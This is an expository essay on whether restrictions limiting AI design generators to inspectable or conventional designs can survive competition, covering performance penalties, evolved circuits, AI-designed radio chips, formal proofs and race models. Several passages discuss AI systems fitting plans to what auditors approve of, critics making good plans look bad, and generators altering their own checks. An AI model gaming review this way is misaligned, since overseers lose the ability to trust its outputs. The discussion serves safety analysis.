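# Whether design-space restrictions on AI generators can survive competition among firms and states

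## What it means to restrict an AI design generator

A design generator is an AI system that outputs designs for things people build or run, such as circuits, structures, molecules or software. Its design space is the set of designs it is able, or allowed, to propose. Human engineers have not tried much of this space, and some designs in it may work well even though no reviewer can understand how. A design-space restriction is a proposed safeguard that allows a generator to propose, or a builder to build, only designs that people can inspect or that resemble known practice. The restriction reduces performance somewhat, so competing firms and states have a reason to avoid it.

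*The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, a thought experiment by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020), illustrates the hazard behind the proposal. Someone asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to OpenAI's language models, for a fusion generator cheap and simple enough to build in a garage. The design works, the user posts the plans online, and soon people everywhere have clean power. But the design can also be easily turned into a bomb. A direct question would have revealed this, but the user asked only about power, and the output covered only that. Eventually someone works it out, and people can then build thermonuclear warheads in their garages.

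The argument requires only a design that meets its specification and has a dangerous property that the specification leaves out. It doesn't depend on the fusion example, in which the physics is fanciful. One commenter on the post pointed out that an amateur bomb-maker also has to obtain the materials and hide the work.

### Why the hazard stays in, and why review misses it

Engineers rarely write down everything they want. In *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation*, Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues (2025) call the unwritten requirements "latent" and give the example of a rain jacket. If the jacket is scored only on how well it performs in the rain, toxic "forever chemicals" make a good coating. A human designer who thinks about health and the environment leaves them out without being told.

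Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) formalise the worry in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. Suppose people care about L attributes of an outcome, but the optimiser's objective (the proxy) includes only J of them, with J < L. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each attribute k has a floor, b_k, below which it cannot fall. If the proxy is continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes it includes, and the optimisation settles at some point, then every omitted attribute is at its floor there. If one were above its floor, the optimiser could raise the score by shifting resources from it to an included attribute, so the process would not yet have settled.

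It is less clear how far this applies to a garage reactor. If making the reactor hard to weaponise costs money, a search for the cheapest reactor will remove that protection. If it costs nothing, we can't tell from the theorem whether the search will keep the protection or remove it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also allow that the optimisation may never settle, and that if it does, the result need not be bad. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) leaves a similar gap, since it proves that catastrophic proxies exist for a wide class of alignment tests but doesn't estimate how likely they are.

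Building a good model of people into the generator would help it fill in what the specification omits, but it would also make audits of its designs less trustworthy. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) imagine an AI system that plans mass transit for a new city, and people who audit the plan. If the system has no model of human approval, the auditors' approval is decent evidence that the plan is good. A system with such a model may instead have fitted the plan to what auditors approve of, much as a pupil can pass an exam by studying only old papers without learning the subject. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore want more work on systems without human models, though they admit that explicit specifications usually leave out things people care about. Auditors of such systems would therefore have more flaws to catch.

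The audit may still fail. Wentworth argues that a person facing a system too complicated for people "won't even know the right questions to ask". In the discussion under his later post, *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* (2022), another researcher proposed a catch-all question: will we be happy with the outcome? Wentworth replied that this still allows effects that people would mind but never notice. Kumar added that, in training, sensors and test runs can score whether a machine works, but no comparable instrument can score whether people will be glad they built it. Another commenter suggested rewarding an AI for critiques that turn readers against a plan, but acknowledged that such a critic may learn to make good plans look bad too. Göpfert and colleagues also expect people to check less as generators make fewer errors, which gives each remaining error a better chance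 of getting through.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought Wentworth's claim was too strong. He answered that nothing is inherently safe, and that accident rates have probably fallen for centuries as people learned how accidents happen and built tools to prevent them. His reply is fair for technologies that fail often and on a small scale, because people can learn from each failure. It is weaker for plans that anyone can download, because nobody can recall them after the first accident.

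### Search and design

Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) traces the reviewer's difficulty to how an artefact is made. In search, an engineer writes an objective function, a formula that scores candidates, and a computer tries candidates until one scores well. Machine learning works this way. In design, as Flint uses the word, people alternate between construction, putting materials together and seeing what happens, and factorisation, rearranging the result into pieces that each have a short description. For example, a programmer with a long tangle of code moves one chunk into a function and labels it with its inputs and outputs, so that nobody needs to remember what is inside.

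Flint calls such a description a "helpful story". It must be simple, and accurate in the sense that people who treat the thing as being that simple are neither harmed nor surprised. An artefact is comprehensible if it has a helpful story and its parts are also comprehensible, with only a limited amount of glue joining them at each level. A car meets this definition, but a tree still does not after centuries of study.

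Design produces an artefact together with a story of how it works, whereas search produces only the artefact. Flint argues that the vast majority of possible programs are tangles, so a process that scores only results will almost always land on one. This doesn't hurt performance, but it does hurt trust, because without a story the reviewer has only tests, which cover only the cases somebody tried. A neural network that has learned to sort integers may pass every test and still be untested on longer lists and larger numbers. Flint notes that for a new aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration relies on the manufacturer's description of each subsystem as well as on trials of the aircraft.

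Chip designers now face the same problem. In *Academia x Industry*, a joint paper from Meta, New York University and Stanford University, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe that when a chip-design agent is rewarded only for correctness, or only for power, performance and area, nothing in the reward keeps its designs to patterns that people can interpret. Reviewers check a human-designed chip by tracing the rationale, comparing the circuit with known ones and drawing on years of experience. These methods fail when a correct circuit has no recognisable pattern. Lee and colleagues also see a benefit in giving the agent more freedom, because it may find circuits that no engineer would have conceived.

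Flint hoped that machines could one day produce artefact and story together, but in 2020 nobody knew how. Partial versions now exist. In de Campos, Drygala and colleagues' *Generative Design with Real-time Physics Explainability* (2026), one neural network works backwards from the required performance to a design, and a second generative model simulates the physics, so that an engineer can see why a proposed airfoil or combustor should meet its requirements. But the explanation covers only those requirements, so it leaves out any hazard that nobody listed.

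### Inspectable designs and conventional designs

An inspectable design is one whose working and hazards a qualified human reviewer can trace in the time available. A circuit that is inspectable for one team with a year to study it may therefore be opaque to another team with only a week, so somebody has to check that the reviewers understand the design. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) recommends that engineers treat understanding as an explicit object of their work rather than assume that anyone with experience has it.

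A conventional design is built from parts and arrangements with a record of use. It offers a different kind of assurance from review, because users have already run into hazards that no reviewer would have thought to ask about, and engineers have had time to fix them.

A design can be inspectable without being conventional. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model runs standard engineering software in a loop. One program removes lightly stressed material to find a layout, another adjusts the dimensions against simulated wind and waves, and the system revises its settings whenever a candidate breaks a strength or fatigue limit. The team used it to design a floating foundation for a 20-megawatt wind turbine. Floating platforms of this general type have been at sea for years, but the team's benchmark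 at that size was the world's first demonstration unit, so there is almost no record of use. A panel from the China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures, sent three rounds of queries on stability, strength, fatigue and moorings, and the team traced each disputed figure to the calculation behind it. After some refinements, the society granted approval in principle. The approval covers only the concept, and a log of calculations is not quite the same as an understanding of the structure, but the panel was able to check the load paths and stress limits.

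The reverse case can arise without AI. Flint describes a house where people have strung electrical cables for years without removing the old ones. Each cable is an ordinary product with a long track record, but nobody can understand the wiring as a whole because there are too many cables to keep in mind.

A restriction can require designs to be conventional, inspectable, or both. Allowing only conventional designs would probably have barred the wind foundation, and allowing only inspectable ones would bar the wiring. Requiring both is the most cautious choice, but it carries the largest performance penalty, which is the fraction of performance lost by using the best permitted design instead of the best design overall. Researchers have measured this penalty in only some fields.

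The closest published proposal comes from Göpfert and colleagues. Their principle of "explainable design" is an inspectability rule, requiring the people responsible to understand a result well enough to judge its safety. Their "constrained design" calls for narrow tasks and objectives, which is looser than requiring known practice. But they do treat an unnecessary feature as a warning sign, because it may have a harmful second function.

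### Three places to put the rule

Regulators could attach the restriction to the generator, to the design file or to the thing built. The wind foundation illustrates all three.

The language model in Yu and colleagues' generator can call only approved tools, and candidates that fail limits drawn from the classification society's rules go back for revision. A design-space restriction could work the same way, so that the generator never outputs a forbidden design. Only a restriction inside the generator acts before dangerous plans exist, as the fusion case requires. However, it binds only generators whose developers install it and whose users cannot remove it. Göpfert and colleagues add that a generator must not check its own designs or alter its own requirements, because any bad design passes if the test changes. Yu and colleagues' generator, however, uses an internal scoring module to decide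 when to stop, and they treat the society's approval as proof that the module's scores predict a regulator's judgement. They submitted only one design, which is weak evidence for that claim.

Reviewers enforce a rule on the design file by examining a dossier, which here contains drawings, stability calculations and mooring reports. They do not need to know which generator produced the design, or even whether an AI produced it. Such a rule is strongest at a chokepoint, a step such as certification or chip fabrication that most designs must pass through and few parties control.

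The built product is subject to fabrication inspection and final type approval, and the wind foundation has yet to undergo either. A rule at this stage can govern market access, binding anyone who sells or operates the product in a territory, wherever it was designed or made. But the rule takes effect late, since the plans have been online for months by the time an inspector visits the garage.

### What the restriction can and cannot buy

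The restriction is meant to give reviewers a chance to find hazards they did not know to ask about. A reviewer who can trace how a reactor confines and releases its energy may notice that it could act as a bomb, which measuring the power output of a sealed unit would not reveal. A record of use also helps, because it draws on the experience of people outside the review panel.

Neither property stops misuse. One commenter read Wentworth's scenario as a story about dangerous technology reaching everyone, which could end badly even with a perfectly aligned AI. On that reading, a clear set of plans doesn't prevent the harm and may even help someone build a bomb.

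Familiar designs can also fail. Wentworth tells from memory a story about an aircraft, possibly the B-52, whose levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by mistake. Any mechanic could have traced what each lever did, and a reviewer looking for strange mechanisms would have approved the cockpit. The problem was that the levers were easy to confuse by hand, and the fix was to put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. Göpfert and colleagues make a related point. They ask for thorough testing alongside explanation because people who believe they understand a design are sometimes wrong.

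As of December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to impose a general design-space restriction on AI generators. The nearest existing requirements apply to licensed engineers. The North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors (2025), in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*, tells them to ensure that they can fully understand and replicate AI results. The California Code of Regulations requires the engineer in charge to know a project well enough to answer questions about its design criteria, methods of analysis and materials. An engineer who strictly followed the North Carolina guidelines could not seal a design she did not understand, which comes close to an inspectability rule but does not limit what the generator can propose.

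If a government adopted a general rule, the rule could erode in four ways. The plainest is performance pressure, in which firms and states drop the rule because rivals without it build better products. In regulatory arbitrage, the rule stays in force but the activity moves to the jurisdiction or authority with the weakest requirements. A waiver lets a named party depart from a rule that still applies to others. In gradual relaxation, regulators loosen the rule in steps that each look small or justified. For example, they may gradually lower a code's design factor, which is the ratio of a material's strength to the stress the code allows.

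## What an inspectable design costs in performance

To put the performance penalty P into numbers, let U be the performance of the best design overall and R that of the best design the restriction permits:

P = (U − R) / U

Suppose the best possible radio amplifier converts 40% of its battery power into signal, and the best inspectable one converts 36%. The penalty is then P = (40 − 36) / 40 = 0.10, or 10%, but it depends on what the engineer measures. To send one watt of signal, the first amplifier draws 2.5 watts and loses 1.5 as heat, while the second draws 2.78 and loses 1.78. The inspectable amplifier therefore produces about 19% more waste heat, which may matter more to a phone maker than the 10% loss in efficiency.

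Requiring an inspectable design cannot improve on the best possible performance, because every permitted design is also a candidate for the best design overall. But nobody knows the true best performance with or without the restriction, so engineers can compare only the best designs they have found so far. The performance penalty will look too large if they haven't searched thoroughly among inspectable designs, and too small if their generator is too weak to find the best unrestricted ones.

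### A circuit and an antenna

The best-known design that departs from familiar forms is a tone detector built at the University of Sussex. Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a genetic algorithm to wire a chip made of small logic cells that software can reconnect. In each generation, the algorithm scored 50 candidates, each a string of 1,800 bits that configured a block of 100 cells, and bred the next generation from the better ones, with random changes. The circuit had to hold its output at 5 volts for one of two tones, 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and at 0 volts for the other. It had no clock or other timing components, although a signal crosses each cell in a few nanoseconds, roughly 100,000 times faster than the tones oscillate.

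After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the best circuit switched cleanly between the two voltages. Thompson then froze cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no connected path to the output. They must have influenced their neighbours some other way, and Thompson could only suggest possible routes, such as the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

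Thompson's account of why this happened also explains where a performance penalty would come from. No human designer can solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon in a circuit, so designers break the circuit into parts, limit how the parts may interact, and repeat this at each level. Those limits let a reviewer trace the circuit, but they also rule out potentially useful physical effects that the genetic algorithm, which had no such limits, was free to use.

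It is harder to say how much the limits reduce performance. Thompson thought it reasonable to claim that a human designer would need significantly more silicon, but reported no human design for comparison and admitted that a "genius" designer might prove the claim wrong. The evolved circuit was also fragile. It worked perfectly only over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, and its score fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, though another 100 generations of evolution restored it. For this circuit, then, the performance penalty is a plausible assumption.

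*Automated Antenna Design with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Linden, Hornby and colleagues, 2006) compares an evolved antenna with a conventional one for NASA's Space Technology 5 mission. The mission launched three satellites in March 2006, each with one antenna on top and one underneath. A contractor had designed a conventional antenna, a helix of four wires. The evolutionary program produced a single bent wire with an "unusual organic looking structure" that expert designers would have been unlikely to draw. On a mock-up of the satellite, two of the contractor's antennas reached 38% efficiency, one of each kind reached 80%, and two evolved antennas reached 93%. The evolved design took about three person-months of work, compared with five for the contractor's, and when the mission's orbit changed, the team had a new antenna within a month.

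With these figures, the formula gives a penalty of (93 − 38) / 93, or about 59%. A rule requiring only one of the two antennas to be conventional would have given a penalty of 14%. But the 38% comes from one contractor's design, and another conventional antenna might have done much better. The 93% is not the best an unrestricted search could reach either, since the engineers had already limited the search to a single unbranched wire, partly because branching antennas were hard to build precisely. The test plots also show a different evolved antenna from the one that flew.

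A rule requiring inspectable designs might have allowed the antenna, though a rule requiring conventional designs would have excluded it. The antenna is a piece of bent wire, and engineers can simulate its radiation and then measure it in a test chamber. They may not know why that shape works so well, but it has little room for a hidden mechanism.

### Radio chips from 2023 to 2026

Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton University has applied open-ended search to a commercial product, the radio-frequency chips that send and receive signals in phones and car radars. These chips contain passives, metal shapes that match, combine or filter signals without amplifying them. Engineers normally build passives from a few templates. The Princeton method instead divides the area into a grid of tiles. An optimiser fills tiles with metal or leaves them blank until the simulated behaviour meets the specification,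 producing a layout that looks like a QR code.

The group published a power amplifier built this way in 2023. *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (2024) reported a method that produces designs in minutes. Sengupta said of the results, in Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better". In 2025 the group presented amplifiers for frequencies between 30 and 120 GHz, designed automatically from start to finish. Other groups are also working on the problem. In *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*, Gruet (2026) describes a method from the University of Southern California for designing radio chips that traditional engineering could not reach.

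Accounts differ on how much AI-designed radio chips outperform human designs. According to Boing Boing's *AI-designed radio chips look like QR codes and beat human ones*, which summarises an article by Sengupta, the prototypes beat the best silicon circuits on bandwidth, power and efficiency. Electronics For You's *AI Finds RF Chip Designs That Humans Miss* reports only that the layouts matched expert designs and sometimes outperformed them. If the AI layouts often only match expert designs, choosing an inspectable design would sacrifice almost no performance for many chips.

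*AI-Enabled End-to-End Design in RFICs with Controllable Architectural Style* (Zhou, Karahan and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, presents a generator of low-noise amplifiers, the first stage of a radio receiver, with a style setting that runs from "classical" to "non-intuitive". According to Electronics For You, one mode aims for maximum performance and another stays closer to traditional layouts, which engineers can more easily analyse, debug and validate. A team could run both modes on the same specifications, fabricate the results in the same process and compare them. This would measure the penalty for a conventional style far better than the antenna figures do, because the same generator would have searched both spaces. The magazine gives no figure for the difference in performance between the two modes.

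### Whether understanding has to cost anything

Some researchers doubt that inspectable designs perform worse. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019). Rudin writes about predictive models, such as those that estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Courts in the United States use a proprietary model called COMPAS for this, which may draw on more than 130 factors. Rudin points to a model with three short rules about age, sex and prior offences that predicts about as accurately. Rudin argues that complicated models often have little or no advantage when the data consist of meaningful features like these.

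Rudin gives two reasons to expect inspectable models to be about as accurate as opaque ones in general. First, if the data allow many models that are nearly as accurate as the best, at least one of them is likely to be simple. Second, analysts who can see what a model is doing notice errors in the data and fix them, so the next version improves.

The second reason carries over fairly easily to engineering, since engineers who understand a design can also improve it. The argument from numbers is less secure there. Unpredictable noise in the data limits how accurately any model can predict what people do, and simple and complicated models both come close to that limit. An amplifier has physical limits too, but existing designs may be far below them, and any improvement toward them is a real gain in performance.

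Engineering often requires only that a design meet a threshold. The antenna's specification set a minimum signal strength at each angle, and any antenna that met it could fly. If a customer pays nothing for performance beyond the specification, many designs are equally good, and there's a fair chance that one of them is inspectable. The threshold doesn't help when extra performance is worth money, as it was for the satellites, which needed less power when the antenna was more efficient.

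Thompson's circuit shows how much the penalty for an inspectable design depends on which components are allowed. Many people thought it impossible to build a tone detector with 100 cells and no clock, and the circuit that solved the problem relied on effects outside the wiring diagram. Thompson notes that the task would have been trivially easy with a clock or a few timing components, and any competent engineer could have built a circuit that others could follow. So insisting on an inspectable tone detector may mean adding one clock, which is a very small penalty if the clock fits but a serious one if it doesn't.

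Rudin's argument is therefore a good reason not to assume a performance penalty until someone has searched hard for an inspectable design, but it doesn't show that the penalty is small for circuits, engines or molecules.

### What makes the penalty grow

Stronger generators can widen the gap between the best design and the best inspectable one. Suppose the best design today scores 100 (U) and the best inspectable one scores 95 (R), so the penalty P is 5%. If a better generator raises U to 130 and R to 104, P rises to 20%. The penalty rises whenever U grows by a larger percentage than R. This is likely if generators improve while reviewers' ability to follow a design stays about the same, though nobody has tracked U and R over time.

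A shortage of review time also widens the gap. When reviewers have less time for each design, they can trace fewer of them, so R falls even though the designs haven't changed. A reviewer who needs two days per design can handle about 125 a year. A generator that takes ten minutes per design produces that many in under a day. Most of those designs will never be built, so the comparison overstates the problem, but it shows that review capacity will run short before generation capacity does.

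Review also takes time, which the formula leaves out. Electronics Online reports that the Princeton system does in hours what used to take weeks of skilled work. If a reviewer needs weeks to understand the result, the restriction cancels the time saved, even if the approved chip performs as well as the forbidden one.

### Explanations and repairs written by AI

AI can also reduce the penalty by explaining a design that already exists. The explanation moves the unchanged design from the forbidden set into the permitted one, so R rises towards U. Zhou and Sengupta (2026), in *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, tested this on the QR-code layouts. They gave Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic language model, each layout as a grid of text characters, along with reference data on simple shapes, but no calculator or simulator. The model had to write an equivalent circuit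 (a diagram of standard parts that should behave like the layout) and then predict the layout's behaviour from 20 to 100 GHz.

It traced the connections correctly in all 22 layouts, except that it missed one isolated tile. Its numerical predictions were less accurate. For the passives that an optimiser had designed, it predicted the right pattern but placed it about 16% too low in frequency, and it misjudged the intended frequency of all five designs meant for 40 GHz. Most of the error came from the circuits it wrote down, not from its arithmetic.

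The circuits themselves matter most for Rudin's argument. The model described one apparently random layout as a ladder of filter sections followed by an inductor, and it could describe all the optimiser's designs mainly as chains of parts, the form that textbooks teach. If those readings are right, some designs that look alien work in familiar ways, and an engineer could perhaps draw an ordinary version with similar performance. A model trained on textbooks might find textbook circuits everywhere, but Zhou and Sengupta offer some evidence against this, including that the model also did well on random layouts that nobody had designed to do anything.

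Rudin's more general objection is that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be equivalent to it, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and its readers don't know where. This is less of a problem for an equivalent circuit than for most explanations, because a reviewer can simulate the circuit, compare it with a full simulation of the layout and see the 16% error. But the comparison covers only the behaviour that somebody chose to simulate.

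Another drawback of opaque designs, which a performance figure can hide, is that nobody knows how to repair them. When an optimised layout fails or its behaviour shifts after fabrication, engineers have had no established way to find out what went wrong. Over a product's life, this can cancel the performance penalty of an inspectable design. Suppose an opaque machine scores 100 but runs only 90% of the time, because each fault takes weeks to diagnose, while an inspectable machine scores 95 and runs 98% of the time. Over a year, the opaque machine delivers 90 and the inspectable one 93.1. A buyer who counts annual output would choose the inspectable machine even if no rule required it.

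AI repair weakens that advantage. In the second half of the Princeton experiment, the model received seven designs that had failed their specifications. It could change at most twelve tiles in each, with five rounds of simulation. All seven improved, and five met their specifications. In one case the model changed only two tiles, disconnecting a slab of metal from ground and joining it to the signal path. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulation gave 0.46. A repair cost about $3.60 and a reading about $2.20. Zhou and Sengupta did not try random edits on the same budget, so it is unclear how much the repairs depended on the model's understanding of the circuit.

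The same tool therefore makes strange designs easier to inspect, which lowers the penalty for requiring inspection. It also makes them cheaper to maintain, which removes one of the ordinary commercial reasons to avoid them.

### Machine-checked proof

A proof can show that a design has a certain property even if nobody understands the design. A chip that multiplies two 64-bit numbers, for example, has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion pairs a second would take about 10^22 years, but a proof covers them all at once. Engineers first write a mathematical model of how each gate in the chip behaves. Then they write the specification as a formula stating that for every a and b, the output equals a × b. A program searches for a chain of logical steps from the model to the formula, and a much smaller program, called a checker, confirms that each step follows the rules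 of logic.

The search for a proof can be as complicated and opaque as the chip without doing harm, because a faulty proof fails the check. People have to trust the checker, the model and the specification, but they don't have to trust the generator or understand the design.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, aims to extend this from chips to systems such as electricity grids. AI systems would help experts write a model of the relevant part of the world, then search for proofs that the chance of harm stays below a stated limit. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose building the check into equipment. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not run without a proof that the job met its safety specification (The Decoder, *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof*).

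If regulators accepted proofs in place of human inspection, the performance penalty could shrink considerably, since any design with a proof would be permitted, however strange. Dalrymple still requires teams of people to audit the model of the world, but one audited model could serve many designs, so there would be less review work. How much performance would remain is a guess. The programme hopes that safeguarded systems will deliver more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI before the most dangerous period is over, a target it could meet even with a penalty of nearly 95%. It also aims to demonstrate, in simulation, a controller with proven safety limits that outperforms uncertified ones.

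A proof covers only the stated property, and only within the model. A proof that a chip multiplies correctly doesn't exclude an extra circuit that leaks the numbers by radio, because the proven property concerns only the output. Thompson's tone detector shows how the model can fail. In a model where cells affect each other only through wires, one could prove that cells with no wired path to the output don't affect it. The proof would be valid, but an engineer who relied on it to remove those cells would have broken the circuit.

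Likewise, correct proofs that the garage fusion generator produces the promised power and never overheats would not rule out its use as a bomb. Göpfert and colleagues want engineers to spell out constraints more fully as they rely more on AI, but concede that lists of constraints tend to be incomplete.

Incomplete lists have led to failures in conventional engineering too. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that disasters in complex systems often happen while the components are meeting their requirements, because the requirements were faulty or the engineers drew the system's boundary too narrowly and left out the people and institutions around it. They consider proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative. For the most critical systems, where the target may be less than one failure in a billion demands, they want both tests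 and a nearly complete understanding of how the system works.

Since they think such understanding is currently infeasible for AI components, they recommend surrounding those components with guards, simpler systems that monitor the opaque part and intervene when it misbehaves. If generated designs were handled this way, the restriction would apply only to the guard. The generator could design the rest of the machine without restriction, and the penalty would be the guard's price, its weight and the unnecessary shutdowns it causes. But a guard, like a proof, needs a definition of misbehaviour. It can shut down a reactor that gets too hot, but it can't prevent the owner from taking the reactor apart and rebuilding it as a weapon.

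## When competitors drop a rule that costs them performance

A firm that could sell more by building an opaque design has to weigh the extra profit against what the breach might cost it. Let g be the gain from breaking the design-space restriction, q the chance that someone catches the firm, F the penalty, h the expected harm that the breach adds, and L the share of that harm that the firm bears. Breaking the rule is worth g − qF − Lh to the firm, and keeping it is worth nothing extra, so the firm complies when

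g ≤ qF + Lh

Suppose the harm falls entirely on other people (L = 0), the firm would gain $50 million by breaking the rule, and the penalty is $200 million. The firm complies only if q is at least 50/200, or 25%. If the gain doubles to $100 million, q must be at least 50%. Once the gain passes $200 million, inspection can't deter the firm, because even a certain penalty is smaller than the gain. The gain tends to rise with the amount of performance the rule sacrifices, at least where customers pay for extra performance. A fine that deters firms today may therefore stop working when generators improve.

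The condition treats g and h as fixed, but both depend on what rivals do. A firm that breaks the rule alone may win customers from all the others, while a firm that follows its rivals only wins back what it has lost, and adds less harm if the dangerous design is already on sale. For states, F is also close to zero unless other states retaliate, because no higher authority collects fines.

### Two rivals who can retaliate

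Retaliation can do the work of a fine if the rivals expect to meet again. Suppose two firms, or two states, choose in each period whether to comply, with these payoffs to the one choosing:

| | Rival complies | Rival breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 3 | 0 |
| **Break the rule** | 5 | 1 |

In a single period, each competitor does better by breaking the rule, whatever its rival does. Both therefore break it and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

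Now suppose the game repeats, and each side complies until it discovers a breach, then breaks the rule for good. Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of one unit of payoff a period from now. Complying for ever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If the rival takes k periods to respond, a cheater collects 5 in each of those periods and 1 in every period afterwards, which is worth

[5(1 − δ^k) + δ^k]/(1 − δ) = (5 − 4δ^k)/(1 − δ)

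Compliance is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ^k, or

δ^k ≥ 0.5

The discount factor must be at least 0.5 if the rival responds after one period, and at least the fourth root of 0.5, about 0.84, if it responds after four.

So a competitor will comply only if it values a payoff at the end of the lag at least half as much as the same payoff today. A firm that discounts profits at 10% a year would comply even with a lag of seven years. But the discount factor also has to include the chance that the rivalry ends first. If there is a 20% chance each year that a new technology makes the product obsolete, the longest lag that sustains compliance falls to just over two years. If the payoff for breaking the rule alone then rises from 5 to 9, the threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the longest lag falls to about eleven months, which is less time than firms can hide an unusual circuit inside a sealed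 chip.

This kind of compliance is also fragile. If each side expects the other to cheat, cheating from the start is as stable as complying. A false alarm can end the arrangement as surely as a real breach, and the punishment is to abandon the rule both sides wanted to keep.

The game leaves out the risk of a disaster that hurts both rivals, which could make restraint easier. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes that risk. Two firms choose how fast to advance a technology while safety research improves at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low, both race. If it is high, constant racing by both firms is not an equilibrium, because the leader would do better to slow down for a while. In between, mutual racing and mutual restraint can each be an equilibrium.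 In one example from this middle range, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5% less than it would by racing too.

Fudenberg and Koh then let firms hide their progress for a fixed time. At low risk, restraint fails however short the lag is. At high risk, it can survive any lag, and at intermediate risk, it survives only if the lag is below a cutoff. If the risk doesn't depend on how far the leader is ahead of safety, their condition reduces to the same form as δ^k ≥ 0.5, with a different threshold. The lag therefore matters most when a danger is serious enough to worry both firms but not enough to stop either of them alone.

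*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) complicates the case for faster detection. In its model, a firm that stops cannot start again. When news of a stop travels slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. Faster news eventually helps, but it also means that a firm loses less by waiting for its rival to stop first. If each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is rational, a modest improvement in detection can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop at once, and only a larger improvement restores it. This is less of a concern for a design-space restriction than for a permanent halt, since a firm that complies this year can still retaliate next year.

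### Races with one winner

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how far teams cut safety when only the first to finish wins. Each of n teams has a skill level c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins the race. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as disaster.

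Suppose nobody knows any team's skill, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins now carry an extra risk of ε. The teams settle where the gain equals the loss:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose full safety. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, safety is 0.5 and half of all races end in disaster. With five teams and the same values, 80% do. In the two-team case, either halving the enmity, e, or doubling μ removes the risk. A higher μ makes skill count for more relative to skimping on safety. A large performance penalty works like a low μ, because a firm then gains more by dropping the restriction than by engineering well.

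These teams care about harm to themselves. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hits every firm equally. The teams still cut corners because they dislike losing to competitors and because each counts only its own losses from a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that risk can rise when teams can see each other's skill. In the two-team example, it rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind gives up more safety to stay in front. This would complicate any agreement that relies on firms disclosing what they can do. But the result depends partly on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins.

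Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relax that assumption by letting luck affect who wins. Their decisiveness parameter sets how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that leads by half a point wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 99% of the time when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When states know only their own capabilities, making everyone's capabilities public reduces the risk unless the race is highly decisive. Most engineering markets are not highly decisive, since the maker of the second-best radio amplifier can still sell amplifiers. The most pessimistic results therefore apply better to a race for a decisive weapon than to most of the products that a design-space restriction would cover.

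The number of competitors matters as well. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper, reports a related result from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues: splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* itself tries to measure how much of the pressure to race comes from the contest between firms and how much from harm they do to each other.)

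Modellers disagree about whether the size of a catastrophe deters anyone. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster that appears identically in every player's payoff cancels out when they decide whether to wait, so they race however large it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, however, a high enough risk makes firms hold back. The result depends on whether a player's own choice changes the risk. A firm that publishes plans for the garage fusion reactor adds almost no harm if a rival is about to publish similar plans anyway, so the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. But if the rival would have held back, the firm causes all of the harm and has a reason to hesitate.

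A competitor's position in the race also affects its willingness to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states. A state that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. A more hostile state that is close behind cuts corners on safety for a chance at the lead. On this model, such a state poses the greatest risk to a restriction.

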